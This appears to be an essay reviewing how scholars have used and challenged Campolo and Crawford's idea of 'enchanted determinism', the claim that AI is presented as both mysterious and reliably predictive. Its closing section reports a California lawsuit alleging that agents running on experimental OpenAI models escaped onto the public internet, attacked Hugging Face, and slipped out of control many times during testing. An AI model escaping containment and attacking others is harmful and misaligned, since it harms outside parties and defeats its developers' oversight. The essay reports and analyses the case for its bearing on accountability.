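It is Lupetti and Murray-Rust who build on Bennett, adopting her description of enchantment as "the experience of being caught up and carried away", a state in which a person feels both charmed and disturbed. People may reasonably want more of that feeling. Campolo and Crawford, however, mean a way of talking that lets the makers of a system escape responsibility. Tracing both ideas to Bennett makes them look like one idea, which makes it seem natural to ask for a better version of enchanted determinism. A lantern could enchant people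 honestly, but it is much harder to imagine an honest way of telling people that nobody can explain a decision about them and that they should trust it anyway.

### Should the black box stay closed?

Marenko (2024) uses the concept directly in *Nonknowledge in Computation*, quoting the definition accurately except for a missing comma. However, Marenko names Crawford before Campolo and incorrectly calls her "Head of Microsoft research".

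Marenko agrees with Campolo and Crawford that AI's promoters present what nobody understands as something occult. But she rejects the usual remedy of demanding transparency. She proposes that artists, designers and other practitioners use AI's unknowability as a material.

Marenko's argument starts with Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Some problems are therefore beyond computation, and she concludes that uncertainty has been central to computing from the start. She then looks for traditions that treat not knowing as useful. The medieval thinker Nicholas of Cusa taught that knowing means knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The Chinese idea of *wu wei*, often translated as "non-action", means acting with the way a situation is already developing instead of forcing it. Marenko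 thinks that practitioners who learn to act this way could resist systems meant to predict and fix what people will become.

The step from Turing to modern AI is weak. An image classifier of the kind Campolo and Crawford describe passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops, so we can predict that it will finish despite Turing's result. Explaining what it has learned is a practical difficulty that better methods might reduce. Marenko treats this difficulty as permanent, whereas Campolo and Crawford said only that deep learning lies outside "present" scientific knowledge.

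Even so, Marenko addresses something Campolo and Crawford left open. They warned that people forced to "cast about for explanations" after a prediction may end up with myths. She picks up the phrase and suggests that interpretation itself could lead back to enchantment. A tidy but false explanation would be worse than admitting ignorance, so her advice about "leaning into the unknowability" may be good for an artist. It is less useful to the applicant with the bad score, who needs a reason or a different decision. For that applicant, following it would mean accepting the problem Campolo and Crawford complained about.

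Marenko also dismisses both stories of rogue robots and enthusiasm for the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass humans, as parts of the same mainstream exaggeration. Crawford made a similar point about dystopians and utopians in *Atlas of AI*, which Marenko does not cite.

### When magic is an accusation

Legal scholars have taken the concept furthest beyond the technology industry. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) appeared in the *TWAIL Review*, named for Third World Approaches to International Law, a movement that examines international law's role in colonial rule.

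They begin by arguing that presenting AI as magical excuses its developers, because any violence that results seems uncontrollable and inevitable. Yet throughout contemporary history, people in power have also associated whole communities with magic, and have used this to justify legal repression, dispossession and colonial conquest. They ask why a description that helped to dispossess and enslave some people now helps an industry.

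Thomasen and Kellen argue that talk of magic serves the same function in the AI industry as in colonialism. It obscures imperial policy by making things incomprehensible, and it helps to dehumanise the people and devalue the land that an empire needs to keep its economic and political dominance. They see the AI industry as a continuation of colonial expansion, and its magical language as part of a much older tradition. They hope that exposing this connection will help to bring about legal limits on the industry's growth.

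Campolo and Crawford mention in a footnote that early anthropologists such as E. B. Tylor and James Frazer regarded magic as a premodern mistake that science would replace, but they do not discuss what colonial governments did with such ideas. Williams supplies some of this history. Anthropologists used to rank societies from "primitive" magic through religion to science, and more recent scholars see this ranking as a product of colonialism, since it confirmed the colonisers' belief that theirs was the only true civilisation. If they are right, the word "magic" was never neutral, and Campolo and Crawford should have said so, since they use Weber's account of a disenchanted West to explain AI.

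The claim of a common function is harder to accept in full. An accusation of sorcery makes someone answerable for harm, often harm they did not cause. Praise for a magical machine has the opposite effect, making its maker less answerable. Even a shared function would not prove that one practice descends from the other. It may be enough to say that in both cases the stronger party chooses the description and benefits from it. That more modest claim would already improve on the 2020 article, in which engineers, critics and journalists all spread the enchantment and it matters little who is speaking.

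Thomasen and Kellen also make the concept more accusatory. They say that people use claims of magic "strategically" to avoid legal or moral responsibility. Campolo and Crawford also think such claims often serve powerful companies, but their account does not require anyone to have planned this.

### Conjurors who know the trick

Intention also matters in writing about hype. Brigitte Nerlich's blog post *Making and unmaking AI metaphors and magic* (Making Science Public, February 2026) connects enchanted determinism with what Peter Nagy and Gina Neff call the "conjuration of algorithms". Nagy and Neff compare the tech industry to stage magicians. By their definition, companies conjure when they deliberately tell stories modelled on magic to manipulate what people think of a technology. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of deceptive design and sustainability, quotes this definition and looks for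 conjuring in interfaces. It notes the irony of an AI "flash" response that appears long after the ordinary web results.

Nerlich writes that this conjuring contributed to enchanted determinism. It probably did, but the two ideas differ because a stage magician knows how the trick works, while the experts whom Campolo and Crawford quote mostly do not. In 2012, for example, the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos told readers of a computing journal that successful applications required a good deal of "black art" that textbooks did not teach. He was describing a gap in his profession's knowledge to his peers. Such a remark becomes conjuration if a company later turns it into advertising, but exposing the advertising will not close the gap in knowledge.

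Nerlich adds chatbots as a source of magical talk, one that Campolo and Crawford could hardly have considered in 2020. When she asked chatbots for metaphors to describe themselves, most of the answers were magical, and she connects these answers with the discourse that developers promote. Later, Anthropic's Claude gave her a much plainer answer, "I'm just text in a box". She suggests that this might be a deliberate attempt at disenchantment, similar to Lupetti and Murray-Rust's principle of manifesting mechanisms, but allows that it might also result from safety guidelines or a different prompt.

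One answer is weak evidence, and the comparison with manifesting mechanisms is generous. The back of the health mirror shows people something about how their data is used, while "text in a box" doesn't explain how the text got there, who trained the model or what happens to the conversation. The phrase sounds modest, but a system described without magical vocabulary can be just as obscure.

Nerlich's summary of the Delft study also slightly overstates its findings. She calls the supernatural approach the most common among the students, but 15 projects took it and 18 used stage magic. She calls the dominance of enchanting projects a "striking empirical finding" and omits Lupetti and Murray-Rust's warning that their course may have produced it.

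### Label, tool or theory?

Nerlich's post uses enchanted determinism mainly as a label for the magical talk that surrounds AI. Lupetti and Murray-Rust discuss the concept at greater length but depend on it little. Their seven principles come from Gell, the craft of stage magic and the student projects, and would stand without the definition of enchanted determinism, which they include twice. Marenko extends the theory by trying to turn the unknown into a resource, and Thomasen and Kellen extend it by describing the colonial history of talk about magic.

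Nerlich, Marenko and the Delft study do not use the concept as a tool of analysis in the strict sense. That would mean collecting a body of material, such as several years of advertisements for hiring software, and checking how often a claim that nobody can explain the system appears together with a claim that it reliably judges people. Campolo and Crawford themselves relied on selected quotations and three cases, one of them a board game. Complaints about magical technology are much older than their idea. The original part is the combination of mystery and trusted prediction, which is also the part these later users have examined least.

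## Which objections and findings test the concept?

Marenko disagrees with Campolo and Crawford by name, and the HASTAC reviewer disagrees with Crawford, but both mainly dispute what to do about enchanted determinism. The harder objections come from writers who were arguing with someone else and never mention the concept. Some of these objections also apply to Campolo and Crawford, but only if the two made the claims those writers dispute.

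### What counts as magic?

In *Reducing the contingency of the world*, Larsson and Viktorelius (2022) complain that scholars who compare AI to magic seldom know much about magic. They studied a project to build a machine learning system that used past voyages and weather data to predict how a cargo ship would behave, so that the crew could save fuel and still arrive on time. One developer described the system to potential customers as "automagic" and as a "crystal ball". A data science manager disliked these descriptions, because customers who saw the system as "hocus pocus" expected too much of it.

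Both employees took magic to mean something that works perfectly and without effort, as do M. C. Elish and danah boyd, the scholars whom Larsson and Viktorelius criticise most. But anthropologists have found that magic is often expensive and laborious, and that the people who practise it know it can fail. It also coexists with ordinary explanations. In E. E. Evans-Pritchard's classic study, the Azande attributed the collapse of a granary both to termites in its supports and to witchcraft.

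Larsson and Viktorelius do not discuss or cite Campolo and Crawford's 2020 article, although they cite the 2016 piece by Crawford and Calo. Their complaint still applies to the 2020 article. Campolo and Crawford rely on Elish and boyd for some of their remarks on hype, and they never define magic. They mention in a footnote that later anthropologists took magic more seriously than Tylor and Frazer did, but they do not use that work.

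Campolo and Crawford can reasonably reply that they were studying how people talk. What a diviner means by magic doesn't affect what Stuart Russell means when he uses the word about deep learning.

A smaller example in the paper is more awkward for Campolo and Crawford. Larsson and Viktorelius point out that science does not fully understand the effects of some medical drugs, yet we still count them as technology because their use rests on observation. People can therefore rely on something unexplained without being enchanted by it, and a drug company cannot escape a lawsuit just by saying that it doesn't know how its pill works. A missing explanation creates "power without responsibility" only if courts and regulators accept it as an excuse.

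Campolo and Crawford say that enchanted determinism operates when systems succeed, but the comparison with oracles also covers failure. On the ships, people kept trusting the method when it failed. The system's estimates often contradicted the crews' own experience, and many predictions disappointed their users. People sometimes blamed the model's design, but they frequently gave other reasons, such as someone using the tool incorrectly. Larsson and Viktorelius compare this to divination, where a failed prophecy may mean only that someone performed the ritual badly or misread the answer. In this comparison, the data scientists, who translate between the model and the crew, become "sort of ritual experts". This fits Campolo and Crawford's argument about responsibility well, since people can blame a user for misusing the tool before they blame its maker.

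Larsson and Viktorelius limit their comparison between machine learning and a bone oracle. Engineers can systematically test a model's predictions but not an oracle's, and machine learning is better at reducing uncertainty. They add that a system with a margin of error may still be worth having if it outperforms people. That is reasonable for decisions about a ship's fuel, because the captain can compare the predicted arrival time with the real one. It is harder to apply to bail, since a defendant who stays in jail because of a risk score never gets the chance to prove the score wrong.

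### What if the systems really work?

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer agree that there is plenty of hype about AI, but they think critics who concentrate on exposing false promises miss the purposes for which powerful people use it. They also think most of the harm would continue even if the advertising became honest.

Blix and Glimmer's best example is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department program that uses AI to scan social media posts and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. The software will certainly flag some of the wrong people. Blix and Glimmer argue that this hardly matters to officials who want more deportations and fewer critics, because unpredictable mistakes make everybody careful about what they say. They argue similarly that an employer can use the threat of replacement to keep wages down even if the AI would do the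 job somewhat worse, much as IKEA took customers from makers of sturdier furniture.

Campolo and Crawford had already answered part of this objection. Their concept covers systems that succeed, and they close by asking whose interests such talk serves, which is nearly the question Blix and Glimmer want critics to ask.

But the visa case doesn't fit enchanted determinism either, because nobody involved has to believe that the software sees into people's characters. The officials don't need it to be accurate, and the students may be frightened precisely because it is inaccurate and nobody can tell whom it will pick next. Mystery is politically useful here even if nobody trusts the predictions, so enchanted determinism describes only one of the ways in which an opaque system gives power to the people who run it. However, Blix and Glimmer infer the officials' aims from their policies, and they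 admit that someone at the State Department may simply have believed the sales pitch, in which case enchanted determinism would fit.

Mathematics more directly tests what Campolo and Crawford said about AI's abilities. "We are not being confronted with a sublime form of superhuman intelligence", they wrote in 2020, but with complex statistical modelling. Crawford's phrase in *Atlas of AI* was "statistical analysis at scale". Campolo and Crawford also found it hard to distinguish researchers' hopes of soon understanding deep learning from John McCarthy's "still unrealized optimism" of 1961.

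In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

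If "superhuman" means doing what the best human experts had tried and failed to do, these systems are superhuman in parts of mathematics, and Campolo and Crawford's denial no longer holds there. McCarthy's optimism has also proved more justified than they expected, although he thought people would first have to formalise each task, a step that deep learning largely skips. "Statistical analysis" may still fairly describe how such models learn, but that description doesn't set a limit on what they can do once trained.

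The results also show that making a system sound unimpressive is a weak way to dispel enchantment. Campolo and Crawford tried this with AlphaGo but described its search incorrectly. Exhaustive search would be a poor explanation of the Jacobian counterexample too. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

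Tao's remark also suggests why the rest of Campolo and Crawford's argument still holds. A mathematician can check a counterexample without knowing how the model found it. The main result on the Poincaré conjecture comes with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In both cases, the answer includes the reasons for accepting it, even if the process that produced it is mysterious. A prediction that somebody will commit a crime includes no such reasons, and a computer has no equivalent way to check it.

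Campolo and Crawford deny that the models have superhuman intelligence, and in the same sentence they object that the models lack the social and historical context to make predictions about people responsibly. Success in algebra does not answer that objection. Campolo and Crawford could give up the denial and keep their whole case about accountability. The case might even be stronger, because a company that builds something more capable has more to answer for. Blix and Glimmer have a similar concession to make. Their claim that AI models are "by design, incapable of not bullshitting" is hard to square with a formally checked proof, but their argument about visas and wages does not depend on that claim.

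### Can experts explain the systems now?

The other half of the concept, the mystery, depends on experts being unable to explain deep learning, but some now say they can explain a good deal of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the standard view that a neuron usually mixes several unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's researchers reported a compatible finding in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

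How much this weakens the premise depends on which mystery is meant, because Campolo and Crawford conflate two. The technical papers they quote are mostly about why neural networks learn so well, which is also Russell's puzzle. A catalogue of what each neuron does would not solve it. The saliency masks and feature visualisations they discuss later concern what a particular trained network is responding to, which is a different question. The 2026 findings are real progress on that second question, although a list of what each neuron does still does not explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce one answer.

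The findings weaken the case for a trade-off that Campolo and Crawford describe, in which people must supposedly give up causal explanations to get superhuman accuracy. If most neurons turn out to be readable, a company can no longer claim that high performance naturally requires opacity. It also has a weaker excuse when something goes wrong, because it could have looked inside the model and did not.

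"Interpretability for whom?" is still a good question, however, because a defendant cannot interpret a model's neurons. Campolo and Crawford point out that people change their behaviour when a classification matters to them, and that their ability to do so depends on what they know and on their social position. Suppose a bank told every applicant exactly which features of their account had lowered their score. An applicant with savings and an accountant could rearrange their finances before applying again, while a poor applicant would learn the reason but lack the means to act on it. Better interpretability tools may also increase the authority of the people Larsson and Viktorelius call ritual experts, because outsiders would still need someone to explain the results.

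### Who finds AI magical?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) supplies some of the evidence about users that the 2020 article lacks. Tully and colleagues tested people's factual knowledge of AI and measured how willing they were to use it. Those who knew less tended to be more willing. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

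In most of the seven studies, people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. In the fourth, 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population answered 25 questions about AI. They then rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, including inventing a recipe and training new employees. Each extra correct answer went with a preference for AI about 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale, or roughly one point for every ten answers. People who knew less also found AI more magical, which explained roughly a tenth to a third of the difference in preference, judging by the range reported for this indirect effect.

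The fifth study, of 1,000 people with a 17-question test, is the most interesting for Campolo and Crawford, because it measured several attitudes together:

| Attitude, on a seven-point scale | Change with each extra correct answer |
|---|---|
| AI seems magical | −0.13 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 |
| AI is capable | +0.07 |
| AI threatens people's humanity | −0.09 |
| Openness to AI products | −0.04 |

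In this study, people who knew less about AI were more open to it, more in awe of it and more afraid of it, which gives some support to Crawford's idea that hope and fear belong together. But they also thought AI was less capable, whereas enchanted determinism is supposed to combine mystery with confidence in what the machine can do.

That result counts against the concept, though it doesn't refute it. Tully and colleagues measured capability by asking about tasks such as composing a song, playing the piano and flying a plane. None of these involves judging a person, so somebody could doubt that AI can fly a plane and still believe what it says about a job applicant. The measure of openness is also loose, since one of its four items is only about whether AI will profoundly change the respondent's daily life. The link with openness was small in this study. Tully and colleagues also compared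 people who already differed in knowledge rather than teaching anyone, so we can't be sure that a course on neural networks would make the same person less willing to use them.

The kind of task also mattered. In the seventh study, with 1,006 people and ten tasks, those who knew less preferred AI more for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, while those who knew more preferred it more for the other tasks. This may count against Campolo and Crawford's account of lending and bail. A credit score looks more like arithmetic than empathy, and if people see it that way, AI may seem least magical in one of the areas that most worried Campolo and Crawford. People may accept a score because it looks like plain calculation, which would fit Weber's idea of disenchantment better than enchanted determinism.

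The paper does support Campolo and Crawford's suspicion that magical talk serves commercial interests. Tully and colleagues advise companies to target customers who know less about AI and to "highlight the perceived magicalness" of AI in their marketing. The abstract of Longoni's *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, posted while the paper was in press, was more direct, suggesting that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption".

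### Does unpredictability still protect developers?

Tully and colleagues measured people's willingness to use AI, not whom they blame when it does harm. Someone can find a chatbot magical and still want to sue the company that made it. Whether AI's mystery protects its developers is partly for the courts to decide, and California has now brought that question before a court.

In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16 the California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days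 later. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and also calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost.

Williams had observed that hype lets developers claim to have built something of great power over which they have no responsibility or control. California also argues that the models are powerful and hard to control, but concludes that the developer is responsible. Its lawyers write that the models "do not behave predictably" and that OpenAI knew this. They therefore call the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. These claims are consistent, since a developer can foresee that a poorly contained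 model may cause harm without being able to predict the particular harm.

If the court agrees, "how could we have known?" becomes a poor defence. The nonprofits suing OpenAI and its competitors make a similar argument, but California can point to an attack that has already happened.

The state's lawyers are also careful about who did what. They dismiss "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, and although they describe the agents as launching the attack, in the next sentence they call it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". They allege that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. This is a complaint about supervision, so their case does not depend on anyone explaining what a neuron in the model does.

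Some of the obscurity they complain about has nothing to do with neural networks. Smalley reports that the state alleges OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state also says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, it is ordinary mystification, which advances in interpretability would not fix.

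OpenAI answers that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also objects that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Campolo and Crawford expected a different excuse, that nobody could have known. OpenAI's objection may be a fair complaint about being the only defendant, but it also suggests that the danger was foreseeable.

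The suit is pending, so a court may still accept unpredictability as a defence. Even a complete victory for California would not settle the matter for the people Campolo and Crawford had in mind. Hugging Face noticed the attack, knew whom to contact and had a state attorney general take up its complaint, but a tenant or job applicant whom a model has scored as a bad risk may never learn that a model was used.
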